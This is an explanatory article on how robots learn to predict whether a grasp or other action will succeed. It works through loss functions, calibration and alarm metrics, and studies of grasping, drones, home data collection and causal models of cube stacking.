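# Predicting Whether a Robot's Action Will Succeed: Learning from Past Trials and the Limits of Narrow Experience

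## What a success predictor estimates and what it learns from

A success predictor is a model that estimates, before a robot acts, the probability that the action will work. It learns from records of earlier attempts, each containing the robot's camera and joint sensor readings, the movement it made, and the outcome. Engineers use the estimate to choose the most promising of several possible movements, or to stop the robot from trying one that is very unlikely to work. Laboratories have used success predictors for at least a decade, at first mostly for grasping, and more recently for robots that carry out longer household chores from written instructions. But a robot in use will sooner or later encounter something its records don't cover.

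A trial is one recorded attempt, and a run is a trial of many steps. The policy is the program that turns observations into movements. In current robots, it is usually a neural network that learned by imitating demonstrations (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the white mug on the plate" and outputs robot movements. As *SAFE* (2025) describes, the VLA produces a short chunk of movements, the robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the VLA then plans again from new images.

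### The quantity

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) built a network that predicts whether a single grasp will succeed. It takes a camera image and a candidate motor command, which the robot could carry out next but has not yet. It outputs the probability that moving the gripper along the commanded path and then closing it will pick something up.

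Longer tasks complicate matters, because a quarter of a second of arm movement does not put a cube away. Whether the job gets done also depends on everything the robot does afterwards. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore define the target as the chance that the whole task eventually succeeds, if the robot takes the candidate action U in context x and the policy π chooses every action after that:

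Q(x, U) = Pr(y = 1 | x, U; π thereafter)

Here y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the context x includes only what the robot has sensed. If a full mug and an empty one look the same to the camera, they get the same estimate, and the correct value is an average over the two. The probability of success also depends on the policy that controls the robot's next actions. After the same reach towards the mug, it might be 0.9 with a skilled policy and 0.4 with a clumsy one, so retraining the policy changes the quantity that the predictor is supposed to estimate.

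### From records to a decision

Hsieh and colleagues first collected logs from π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that they froze so it would not change further. It attempted each of four simulated tasks 100 times, and at every decision they stored the images, the robot's joint and gripper state, and the executed movements. They also kept 150 runs from a real arm.

Each trial also needs a label, and assigning it takes care. On the real arm, an operator marked each run as a success, a failure, an intervention or an error. The researchers counted interventions as failures and discarded runs marked as errors. Levine and colleagues had their robots label their own trials. If the fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart, the robot was presumably holding something. That check missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it held, and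 compared the pictures.

A newer option is to ask a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. In *InSight* (2026), such a model receives one image from before the action and one from after, and decides whether the robot completed the task. These models make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded attempts. The best reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly) of 0.77, while guessing gives 0.5. On assembly tasks that depend on physical contact, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". A predictor trained on such labels will learn the same bias.

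Long runs pose another labelling problem because every decision in a run is labelled with the final outcome. A good reach is therefore labelled a failure if the robot drops the cube twenty seconds later. With enough runs, these errors partly average out, since good reaches occur more often in runs that end well. Hsieh and colleagues still list the coarseness of these labels among their limitations.

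Then the engineers fit a classifier, nearly always by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For N recorded examples with outcomes yᵢ and predicted success probabilities pᵢ, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ { yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) }

Only one of the two terms counts for each example. Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 probability of success. If the action succeeds, the penalty is −log 0.9, about 0.11. If it fails, the penalty is −log 0.1, about 2.3. At a prediction of 0.99, the penalty for a failure is about 4.6. The penalty for a wrong prediction grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty.

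The loss also favours accurate probabilities, which is why it is used. If the robot tries the same thing n times and succeeds k times, the total loss for a predicted success probability p is −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p), as given in *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies* (2026). Setting the derivative to zero yields p = k/n, the observed success rate. With seven successes in ten, the average loss per trial is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0.76 for 0.9. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017), a grasp-planning system, relies on the general result that the true success probability minimises the expected loss if the network is flexible enough to represent it. With real data, though, the loss is summed only over recorded trials, so a model can be wildly wrong about a situation that never occurred in them without increasing its loss.

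At each decision, Hsieh and colleagues draw two candidate actions from the frozen VLA, score both with the success predictor, and execute the one with the higher score. Average success in simulation rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, while picking one of the two at random gave 77.5%, so the gain came from the scoring and not from having a second candidate. On a real arm, with 50 trials per task and method, average success across three tasks rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. The largest gain was on putting a plushie on a plate (64% to 94%), where the VLA alone sometimes closed the gripper before it reached the toy. The gain on the drawer task, from 19 successes to 26, could be due to chance. The researchers trained a separate predictor for every task, so these results only cover tasks the predictor was trained on.

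A robot that always picks the better of two candidate actions never declines to act. If the candidates score 0.2 and 0.1, it executes the one that scored 0.2. To decline, it needs a threshold, as in *Multi-Task Domain Adaptation for Deep Learning of Instance Grasping from Simulation* (2017), where the robot executes a grasp only if the predicted probability of success exceeds a set value. *Learning from failure*, a student project by Kurenkov, is a smaller example with rules short enough to read. From logged simulated runs of a book-fetching robot, a program learned decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests. One tree predicted failure if the robot's heading was above 0.025 or at most −0.020 when it started to drive, and success in between. Another predicted failure from the position of the book, and in that case the robot aborted. When the heading was bad, the robot turned to face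 the book instead of aborting, because the tree also showed which headings led to success.

### Three trials, several rules

Karapinar and Sariel's *Cognitive Robots Learning Failure Contexts Through Experimentation* (2015), an extended abstract from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, includes an example short enough to check by hand. A robot makes three attempts at picking up a box and later a fourth.

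| Trial | Shape | Colour | Material | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prism | green | paper | small | success |
| 2 | prism | black | paper | large | success |
| 3 | cylinder | red | paper | large | failure |
| 4 | prism | green | plastic | large | failure |

The method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that account for the successes and exclude the failures. From the first three trials, it derives the rule that prisms succeed and cylinders fail.

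The three trials fit the rule that cylinders fail and other shapes succeed. They also fit the rule that red objects fail and green and black ones succeed, because the only cylinder was also the only red object. Most people would bet on shape because they know something about grippers and curved surfaces and doubt that paint matters, but that knowledge comes from outside the trials. The robot could settle the question by trying a red prism, which it has not yet done.

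Neither rule applies when the robot is given a grey metal sphere, because the shape rule covers only prisms and cylinders and the colour rule covers only red, green and black. Extending the colour rule to "whatever isn't red succeeds" would make the sphere a sure success on the evidence of just two paper prisms. A neural network makes this kind of extension by default. Its last step converts any input into a number between 0 and 1, so it always gives a prediction.

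After the fourth trial, in which the robot fails to pick up a plastic prism, the rules change to predict that paper prisms succeed and anything plastic or cylindrical fails. Every earlier object was paper, so the program could not have identified material as a cause. Colour could still be part of the explanation, because "red or plastic things fail" also fits all four trials. Karapinar and Sariel report that their program gives these rules a probability of 1 because no observation contradicts them, although the rule for cylinders rests on a single attempt.

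Knowledge from outside the trials can help a learner explain failures. In a second experiment, the two researchers forced pick-ups to fail whenever the object lay in a certain area. Standard learning algorithms without background knowledge about locations could not explain the failures correctly. The logic-based learner, which had that knowledge, captured the pattern with 97.06% accuracy.

The training distribution is the mix of situations, actions and outcomes that the trials came from. In the example, these trials used boxes in two shapes, three colours and two materials. Experience is narrow when that mix covers few of the situations or actions the robot will meet in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the conditions of use. It can be mild, such as dimmer light on the same boxes or a delivery in which nine out of ten boxes are cylinders. A novel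 event is a situation, action or way of failing that the training distribution does not contain, such as the metal sphere.

Even a large collection of grasps can cover a narrow range of conditions. Levine and colleagues' robots made hundreds of thousands of attempts, but all on flat surfaces, so the researchers warned that the method was unlikely to work well on shelves or in narrow cubbies. However, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* that an extremely unlikely environment can be perfectly benign. A novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data an input is, therefore does not estimate whether an action will succeed.

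### Before, during and after

Researchers use "failure prediction" and "failure detection" loosely, but the important difference is timing. A success predictor runs before the robot moves, when the robot can still choose another action. A failure monitor runs during the action and raises an alarm if it predicts failure. A judge, like the models in *FailBench*, determines what happened from the finished recording.

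*SAFE* is a monitor. At each step it computes a failure score from the VLA's internal activations, and when the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. *SAFE* sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses scores from past runs. A monitor has more information than a predictor, since it can detect the pot slipping out of the gripper, but it must warn early enough to be useful. The drone in the experiments by Farid and colleagues needs about half a second to stop and receives 20 images a second, so an alarm must come about ten images before the collision.

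In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) trained one model to estimate success throughout a run and also used it to choose among sampled actions. They report a 15% increase in the success rate of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on a simulated benchmark.

Predicting success is separate from forecasting wear, which estimates when a part such as a gearbox or a finger pad will give out, perhaps months from now, whatever task the robot is doing. In success prediction, wear is only one more condition under which the robot acts. The grippers used by Levine and colleagues wore down unevenly and changed shape over months of data collection, which added variety to the trials, but the network estimated only whether a grasp would work.

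### How to tell whether the numbers are any good

A miss is a failed run in which the monitor raised no alarm before the failure, and a false alarm is a successful run in which it raised at least one. The miss rate is the share of failed runs that were missed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that had a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Because an alarm at any step counts, longer successful runs give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

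Plain accuracy, the share of all runs classified correctly, hides this trade-off. Farid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example. The robot observes a number o, and an unseen disturbance is added to it. Both are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if the sum reaches 1, which happens in 12.5% of cases. For a positive o the chance of failure is o/2, which never exceeds one half, so the most accurate classifier always predicts "success" and misses every failure, even with unlimited data. To address this, they weight misses and false alarms separately. It also helps to keep the probability, because failure probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 both round to "success" and an operator would want to know which one it was.

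AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failed runs scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a failure and a success, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5 however rare failures are, which *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* presents as an advantage.

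A robot needs only a correct ranking to pick the better of two candidate actions. It also needs calibrated predictions if it is to decline actions that score below 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the actions given 0.8 should succeed. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on ranking. Researchers check calibration by sorting predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the observed success rate.

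Francis-Meretzki and colleagues note that good calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time, a model that predicts 0.7 for every action is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the robot choose between actions. The researchers use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, which penalises both poor calibration and failure to tell actions apart. The constant model scores 0.21 (lower is better). A model that correctly gives half the actions 0.95 and the other half 0.45 has the same average prediction and is just as well calibrated, but it scores about 0.15 because it separates the actions more likely to succeed from those less likely to.

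An operator cannot tell from any of these measures how often an alarm will be right, because that depends on how common failures are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but also raises false alarms on 10% of successes. It catches 45 failures, misses 5, and interrupts 95 of the 950 successful runs, so only about a third of its 140 alarms are right. Its accuracy is 90%, lower than the 95% of a monitor that never raises an alarm. On a robot that fails half the time, the same monitor would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones per 1,000 runs, so 90% of its alarms would be right. For even half the alarms on the more reliable robot to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 5%. Whether about two needless interruptions per caught failure are acceptable depends on whether each one pauses the robot briefly or stops a production line, and on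 what the robot would otherwise have broken.

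## Laboratory experiments in which robots learn from their own trials

Early laboratory experiments taught robots to predict the outcome of a single movement, using trials the robots carried out and labelled themselves. Later experiments extended the prediction to whole sequences of movements. The test conditions range from light switches the robot had already practised on to homes it had never entered, so similar success rates can mean very different things.

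### Six switches and drawers

In *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*, Nguyen and Kemp (2012) had a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, learn where to touch six devices to operate them: two drawers, two ordinary light switches and two rocker switches. Five of the devices were in a test house at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and one was in the researchers' laboratory. Replaying a recorded movement would rarely have worked, because the PR2 typically ended up about two centimetres off when it drove back to the same spot, and a light switch is only 0.8 cm wide.

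A person started the training by shining a laser pointer at the device. The robot tried points around that spot until it had one success and one failure, and from then on it chose its own trials. It fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to separate successes from failures using the pixels around each point. It next tried the untried point closest to the boundary, where the classifier was least certain, and then refitted the classifier. It practised opposite movements together, such as closing a drawer after opening it, so nobody had to reset the device. The twelve movements took between 51 and 145 trials each, 1,045 in total.

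In the 110 test trials that followed, the robot succeeded on the first attempt 100 times. In the other ten, it detected the failure, retrained the classifier with the failed point added, and succeeded on the second attempt. Four of these first-attempt failures were on the laboratory's rocker switch, which had only ten test trials. Pushing the middle of that switch was unreliable, so points that looked alike could have contradictory labels.

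The classifiers learned that the robot had to grab the handle to open a drawer but could close one by pushing almost anywhere on the front. On the white drawers, though, the classifier for opening also predicted success for the handle of the drawer below. The robot counted an opening as a success if it had pulled for at least 10 cm without losing its grip, so pulling open either drawer would count.

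Nguyen and Kemp tested each classifier on the same device they had trained it on. They regarded this as an advantage, because a robot that practises where it will later work meets much the same situations again. But the 110 successes don't show how the robot would have done with a seventh device, which it would have had to learn from scratch. A grasping robot can't rely on practising with the objects it will later handle, because new ones keep turning up in the bin or on the table.

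### Sampling, scoring and refining grasps

In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, try to grasp objects on a cluttered white table for 700 hours. For each random grasp, the robot picked a spot near an object and an angle for its two-fingered gripper, closed the fingers and raised the arm 20 cm. A force sensor then detected whether the gripper was holding anything. Only 8% of the 40,287 random grasps succeeded.

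The failures were useful because they gave examples of bad places to grip, which human labels don't reliably provide. People who label photographs tend to mark the handle of a cup and ignore the other places where a gripper could hold it, so an unmarked spot isn't necessarily a bad one.

The network takes as input a small square of the image, centred on the proposed grasp point. It outputs 18 scores, one for each gripper angle in steps of ten degrees. Each trial tests one angle, so it corrects only one of the 18 scores. To choose a grasp, the robot samples many squares, scores each at every angle, and looks for the highest score. In the later rounds of data collection, it sampled 800 squares, which gives 14,400 scores, and chose its next grasp at random, favouring those with high scores.

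For the final tests, the researchers added a step because the Baxter's arm is imprecise. The robot takes its ten best grasps, scores ten neighbouring squares around each, and executes the grasp with the highest average score. It therefore chooses a grasp that scores 0.8 all around over one that scores 0.95 at one point but 0.3 a few millimetres away.

Pinto and Gupta tested the network on recorded grasps of 15 objects that were not in the training data, with equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training on random trials alone, the network classified 76.9% of the grasps correctly. Adding one round of grasps chosen by the network raised this to 79.3%, and the researchers report that about 2,000 such grasps were more useful than 20,000 random ones. The chosen grasps included many that the network had rated highly but that failed, which are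 the most important errors for a robot to correct. A hand-written rule for grasping objects across their narrowest part reached at most 62.1%, even with its settings tuned on the test data.

The robot succeeded in 66% of its grasps on new objects and 73% on familiar objects in new conditions. The drop for new objects was fairly small, but the robot and its gripper had not changed.

The Baxter looked at the table, chose a grasp, and carried it out without looking again. Levine and colleagues instead had their robots choose a new movement two to five times a second as they approached the object. They collected about 800,000 attempts in two months, using 6 to 14 robots at a time. Roughly half of the attempts used random movements, and the rest used the latest version of the network. Each attempt supplied several training examples, one for each image taken along the way. Each example combined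 the image, the movement from the gripper's position at that moment to where it finally closed, and the outcome of the attempt.

Scoring random movements and taking the best one spends most of the effort on poor candidates. Levine and colleagues instead refined the candidates with a search procedure called the cross-entropy method. The robot draws 64 movements at random, scores them all, and keeps the best six. It fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to those six and draws the next 64 from it. If the best six all move the gripper 9 to 11 cm to the left, most of the new candidates will lie around 10 cm to the left. After three rounds, or 192 scores, the robot chooses the best movement it has found.

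The robot then divides the score for closing the gripper where it is by the score for the best movement. If the ratio is above 0.9, as with scores of 0.75 and 0.80, the robot closes the gripper. If the ratio is below one half, as with 0.30 and 0.80, the gripper is probably in a bad place, so the robot raises it while moving. If the ratio is in between, the robot makes the best movement and looks again. Because only the ratio matters, the robot would close the gripper even if the scores were 0.075 and 0.08.

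In tests on objects they had not seen before, with 100 attempts per method, the robots failed 20% of the time. Random grasping failed 69% of the time, and a hand-engineered system with a depth camera failed 35%. A version that looked only once, with the same training data and network design, failed 43% of the time. Letting the robot correct a bad prediction on the way to the object therefore roughly halved the failures without any additional trials.

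More data also helped. When the robots emptied a bin without putting objects back, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed on 47.5% of its grasps. With half of the attempts it failed on 25%, and with all of them on 17.5%. But the later attempts were also better, because they were made using improved networks and contained more steps, so the amount of data doesn't explain all of the improvement.

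Researchers soon built on these grasp predictors. The Dex-Net project trained its network on simulated grasps, and Amazon later built a pick predictor for its warehouse robots.

### From one grasp to a whole sequence

Levine and colleagues trained their network on the assumption that moving the gripper from A to B and then to C has the same effect as moving it straight from A to C. This is false whenever the gripper bumps into something on the way. Sometimes bumping into an object is useful. A ketchup bottle, for example, may be easier to pick up once it is lying down. But a predictor that scores only the next grasp gives the robot no reason to knock the bottle over, because doing so picks up nothing.

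A value function estimates how well the whole remaining sequence will go. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained one for grasping. Their network outputs a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and learns to match this target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation after the action, and the maximum is over all actions a′ the robot could take next. The factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it ends the attempt holding an object above a certain height, and loses 0.05 for every step before that.

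In a made-up example with γ set to 1, grasping the ketchup bottle while it is upright has a value of 0.60. Once the bottle lies flat, the best next action has a value of 0.90. The target for knocking it over is −0.05 + 0.90 = 0.85, which is higher than 0.60, so the robot knocks it over. The network first learns which final movements succeed, and repeated training passes that information back to earlier movements. The real QT-Opt robots learned to knock down a ketchup bottle and to separate blocks that stood too close together.

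Hsieh and colleagues assume that a frozen VLA will choose all later actions. In QT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues instead assume that the robot will choose whichever action the network scores highest, so the network's training target shifts as it improves. The maximum of imperfect scores also tends to be too high. To keep training stable, they use the lower of the values from two older copies of the network.

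Kalashnikov and colleagues collected 580,000 grasps with seven robots, in about 800 robot hours over four months. In the main test, each robot made 102 attempts on objects not seen in training. The network trained on this fixed collection succeeded 87% of the time. The robots then made 28,000 more grasps, about 5% more data, using the current network while training continued, and the success rate rose to 96%. The new grasps were less varied, but the researchers think these grasps exposed the network's overconfident guesses, much as the chosen grasps had done for Pinto and Gupta.

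For comparison, the researchers trained the method of Levine and colleagues on the 400,000 of their own grasps that suited it, and it succeeded 67% of the time. QT-Opt looked further ahead, but it also had more training data and could open and close the gripper during an attempt, which the older method could not, so the 20-point gap can't be attributed to looking ahead alone.

The gap nearly disappeared when a single robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. Over five repetitions, QT-Opt succeeded on 76% of its attempts, and the older method, trained on its original data, succeeded on 72%. The difference is six grasps in 150, which could easily be due to chance. The last objects were usually small ones stuck in a corner.

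The robots' success also depended on which inputs the network received. In separate tests with shorter training on the same 580,000 grasps and their recorded outcomes, the robots succeeded 53% of the time when the network received only the camera image. Adding whether the gripper was open raised this to 58%, and adding the gripper's height above the bin floor raised it to 70%.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence later applied a value function to much longer jobs. In *π∗0.6*, they trained a VLA to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Their value function takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. A failed run counts as a very large number of steps. The network assigns a probability to each of 201 bins, ranging from immediate success to failure, and learns from recorded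 runs with a cross-entropy loss.

This network grades past actions during training, whereas the networks described so far score candidate actions while the robot is working. Suppose it estimates that 60 seconds of work remain. Ten seconds later, the expected estimate is 50. If the network instead estimates 44, the robot's actions in between were 6 seconds better than expected. If the robot had dropped the coffee holder and the estimate had risen to 80, they would have been 30 seconds worse than expected. This difference is called the advantage. Actions whose advantage is above a set threshold get the label "positive", the others get "negative", and the VLA learns to produce either kind depending on which label it is given. When the robot is working, the VLA is always given "positive".

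The researchers then repeat a cycle in which the robot attempts the task, sometimes with a person stepping in to correct it, and each run is labeled a success or failure. They retrain the value function on all the data for that task so far, regrade the actions and retrain the VLA. Each time they start again from the original pretrained networks, because continuing from the latest version can cause drift. The value function therefore reflects new outcomes, but it describes a mixture of human demonstrations and past versions of the robot's policy rather than the current policy alone.

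On espresso and varied laundry, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and at least halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. These results measure the finished policy, which had also learned from human corrections, so they don't show how accurate the value function was. The value function's average output also isn't a success probability. If failure counts as −1 and immediate success as 0, a value of −0.5 could mean either a slow but certain success or an even chance of immediate success or failure. An operator deciding whether to stop the robot would need to distinguish these cases.

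### Learning from collisions

Moving robots can also learn from their failures, but the failures are more expensive. A skilled drone pilot rarely crashes, so a network trained on the pilot's flights has few examples of what to avoid. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, built a drone solely to fly into objects and crashed it 11,500 times. They trained a network on images from these flights, using the safe parts as positive examples and the parts near the crash as negative ones. They report that the network could steer the drone through cluttered spaces with moving people.

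*Collision Replay* (2021) describes the network as classifying whether the drone is "near" or "far" from a collision, which roughly means whether it will hit something within a chosen number of steps. This later study rebuilt the network for its own comparison, and the rebuilt version reached an F1 score of 0.85 for two steps ahead and 0.62 for eight. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure, where 1 is perfect. Collisions further off may well be harder to foresee, but these scores don't establish that, because changing the number of steps also changes how many images count as "near", and that alone can shift the F1 score.

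A drone learns little about avoiding trees from crashing indoors, no matter how often it crashes. In 2017, Richter and Roy addressed this problem explicitly with a collision predictor that falls back on a cautious rule when the scene looks unfamiliar. In effect, the robot uses a novelty score to decide whether to rely on the success predictor at all. As a result, it is sometimes needlessly cautious in strange but harmless places.

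### Grasps from laboratories and grasps from homes

Levine and colleagues had suggested that robots at work would supply the best training data, because the data they recorded would most resemble the situations they'd meet later. In *Robot Learning in Homes* (2018), Gupta, Murali and colleagues tested part of this idea by collecting data outside the laboratory. They built mobile robots for under $3,000 each and recorded about 28,000 grasps in six homes. They wanted to know whether a network trained on these grasps would be better at predicting grasp success and choosing grasps than one trained on laboratory grasps.

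When the network selects the rim of a mug, a cheap robot's arm may close a centimetre to the side. The robot then records a failed grasp at the rim, even though the gripper closed elsewhere. Worn parts and badly aligned cameras cause the same kind of error, so many labels describe grasps at a slightly different spot from the one recorded.

The researchers added a second network to estimate where the gripper had really gone. It considers nine possible positions, the intended one and its neighbours, and gives each a probability based on the image of the scene, the place in the image, and which robot made the attempt. The predicted chance of success is the average over these positions:

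P(success) = Σ P(success | position z) × P(gripper went to z)

Suppose the gripper has a 60% chance of reaching the rim, where grasps succeed 90% of the time, and a 40% chance of landing beside it, where they succeed 20% of the time. The predicted chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the attempt fails, training lowers both the estimated success rate at the rim and the estimated chance that the gripper reaches it. Both networks learn together from the success and failure labels, so nobody has to record where the gripper actually went.

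The first test directly measured how well the network predicted whether a recorded grasp had succeeded, given its place and angle. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on grasps held back from training. "Basic" is Pinto and Gupta's patch-scoring approach, and "Baxter" refers to their data.

| Training data | Network | Baxter, laboratory | Cheap arm, laboratory | Cheap arm, homes |
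|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter, laboratory | basic | 76.9 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| Cheap arm, laboratory | basic | 58.0 | 69.1 | 56.5 |
| Cheap arm, homes | basic | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Cheap arm, laboratory | with noise estimate | 55.0 | 71.2 | 56.1 |
| Cheap arm, homes | with noise estimate | 75.2 | 71.1 | 73.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two basic networks trained on the cheap arm's grasps. They have the same design and learned from the same type of robot, so neither the choice of arm nor the noise estimate can explain the difference between them. On grasps from homes, the network trained in the laboratory was right 56.5% of the time and the one trained in homes 69.9%. The home-trained network, which had broader training data, did at least as well as the other on laboratory grasps. Adding the noise estimate to both networks widened the gap on home grasps to 17 points.

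Networks trained in one laboratory also did poorly on data from another. The network trained on the cheap arm was right only 58.0% of the time on the Baxter's grasps, hardly better than it did in homes, and the Baxter-trained network was right 55.1% of the time on the cheap arm's grasps. The robots differed as well as the rooms, but the network trained in homes was right more than 71% of the time in each laboratory. The laboratory-trained networks seem to have done poorly because each learned from data collected in a single place.

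Even the fairest comparison leaves several possible explanations for its result. Gupta and colleagues don't give the size of the cheap arm's laboratory dataset, so the home-trained network may have had more examples. They also don't say whether the home grasps in this test came from the six training homes. If they did, the network had an advantage that it would lose in a new home. Homes also differ from laboratories in lighting, floors, backgrounds and clutter all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. To find out, someone would have to vary them separately, or train on equal numbers of grasps from one home, two homes and so on.

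The researchers did use new homes for their second test, in which the cheap robot had to pick up objects itself. For each method, it attempted 240 grasps, with 20 unfamiliar objects in four orientations in each of three unseen homes. The home-trained network succeeded 149 times (62%) and the one trained on the Baxter's data 44 times (18%). This 44-point gap is the paper's headline result, but it is a poor measure of the value of home data. The home-trained network had also learned on the type of arm used in the test, rather than on a Baxter, and it had the noise estimate. Dex-Net, which succeeded 69 times, depends on good depth images, and daylight made those from the cheap camera noisy.

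A third test removes some of these advantages. It took place in the researchers' own laboratory and used a Sawyer, an industrial arm that neither network had trained on. The basic network succeeded in 45 of 80 grasps when trained on home data, and in only one when trained on the Baxter's data. The amount of data and the accuracy of its labels can't explain this result, because both should have favoured the Baxter's data. The home data had noisier labels and only 28,000 grasps, against roughly 50,000 from the Baxter. Adding the noise estimate to the home-trained network raised its successes to 62, which suggests that label errors had considerably reduced its performance.

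One success in 80 is suspiciously low, though. Pinto and Gupta's robot succeeded in 8% of its random grasps, and the network trained on its data picked up new objects 66% of the time on the original Baxter. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the objects and set-ups differed, but an unfamiliar background would hardly make a network do worse than random grasping. The cause may be a different camera angle, or objects that appear at a different size in the image. If so, the Sawyer test partly measures how well each network works on a new robot, and training on data from several cheap robots in six homes would help with that too.

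These results support collecting trials in many places, even with worse equipment, but they don't show that six homes are enough. In the three new homes, the home-trained robot succeeded on 57.5% to 70% of its grasps, depending on the home, and failed on 91 of 240 overall.

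## Simulated and generated trials as a source of wider experience

Dex-Net 2.0 (2017) learned to predict grasp success from simulated grasps. A computer can simulate millions of grasps without wearing out a gripper, and it records each outcome, so nobody has to label the grasps. But simulated training evidently had not prepared Dex-Net for the noisy depth images it received when Gupta and colleagues tested it in homes.

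Researchers have since begun to produce failures on purpose because records from real robots contain too few of them. Some choose starting positions at random, some alter movements that would have worked so that they fail, and others create variations on real failures.

### Dropping cubes at random

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, built a success predictor for stacking one 5 cm cube on another. Its four variables are how far the upper cube is off centre in each of two directions, the height from which it drops, and whether it ends up on top. They ran 40,000 simulated stacking attempts with no robot in the simulation. In each attempt, the computer randomly chose offsets of up to 3 cm and a height between 0.5 and 10 cm, let the cube fall, and recorded the result.

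From these records, a program learned a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. For the cubes, it amounts to

P(x, y, h, top) = P(x) P(y) P(h) P(top | x, y, h)

where x and y are the offsets and h is the drop height. The last factor is the success predictor. The program finds the arrows with statistical tests of which variables depend on which others.

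The researchers call the arrows causal because they set the offsets and the height at random, as in a randomised medical trial. Random offsets prevent a learner from attributing to the offset falls that the weight caused, which could happen with a working robot's logs if heavy cubes were both harder to centre and more likely to fall.

Even the causal links a program finds depend on the range of its trials. In the first experiment, off-centre cubes fell more often when dropped from higher up. In a later experiment with mostly low drops, the program found no link between height and success. A robot that learned only from the later trials would ignore height even when about to drop a cube from 10 cm.

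To fill in the table, the program divides each offset into five intervals and the height into three. This gives 75 combinations, with an average of just over 500 simulated stacks each. Before letting go of a cube, the robot looks up its current combination. If the probability of success is above a set threshold, it drops the cube. Otherwise it searches outwards through the table, starting one step away, until it finds a combination above the threshold. It then moves the gripper to the middle of the new interval. The difference between the old combination and the new one also gives an explanation, such as "the cube was too far to the right".

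On 40,000 new simulated stacks, corrections cut the failure rate from 73.8% to 1.9%, a 97% reduction. But a robot that always moved the cube to the middle before letting go would probably do about as well. The model also predicted failure much too often, including for about 42% of the stacks that would have succeeded.

The wide intervals probably explain many of these false alarms. The outermost one runs from about 1.8 to 3 cm off centre, but a 5 cm cube tips over once its centre passes the edge of the cube below, at 2.5 cm. The table has one probability for the whole interval, so a cube at 1.9 cm gets the same estimate as one at 2.9 cm. On the real robot, a cube 2 cm off centre stayed up, although the model had estimated its chance of doing so at less than 20%. Narrower intervals would help, but each would need its own trials.

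This problem grew when the researchers modelled a tower of three cubes stacked on a base. They simulated 800,000 towers and trained one network on all three placements together, so that it could detect small errors adding up. The network's corrections cut the share of towers that fell from 81% to 20%, but it also wrongly flagged about nine in ten of the towers that would have stood. Applying a one-cube model to each placement in turn did slightly better, with 18% of towers falling, and needed a twentieth of the data.

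In one example, the larger network detected a risk that the one-cube model missed. Each cube sat 1 cm too far to the right and 1 cm off along the other axis. The one-cube model predicted that each placement would succeed individually, while the larger network gave the whole tower a 40% chance of success, and its correction moved the first cube closer to the centre. On a real robot, the original tower fell in all three attempts and the corrected one stood in all three. A second example brought the tower experiment to 12 real runs.

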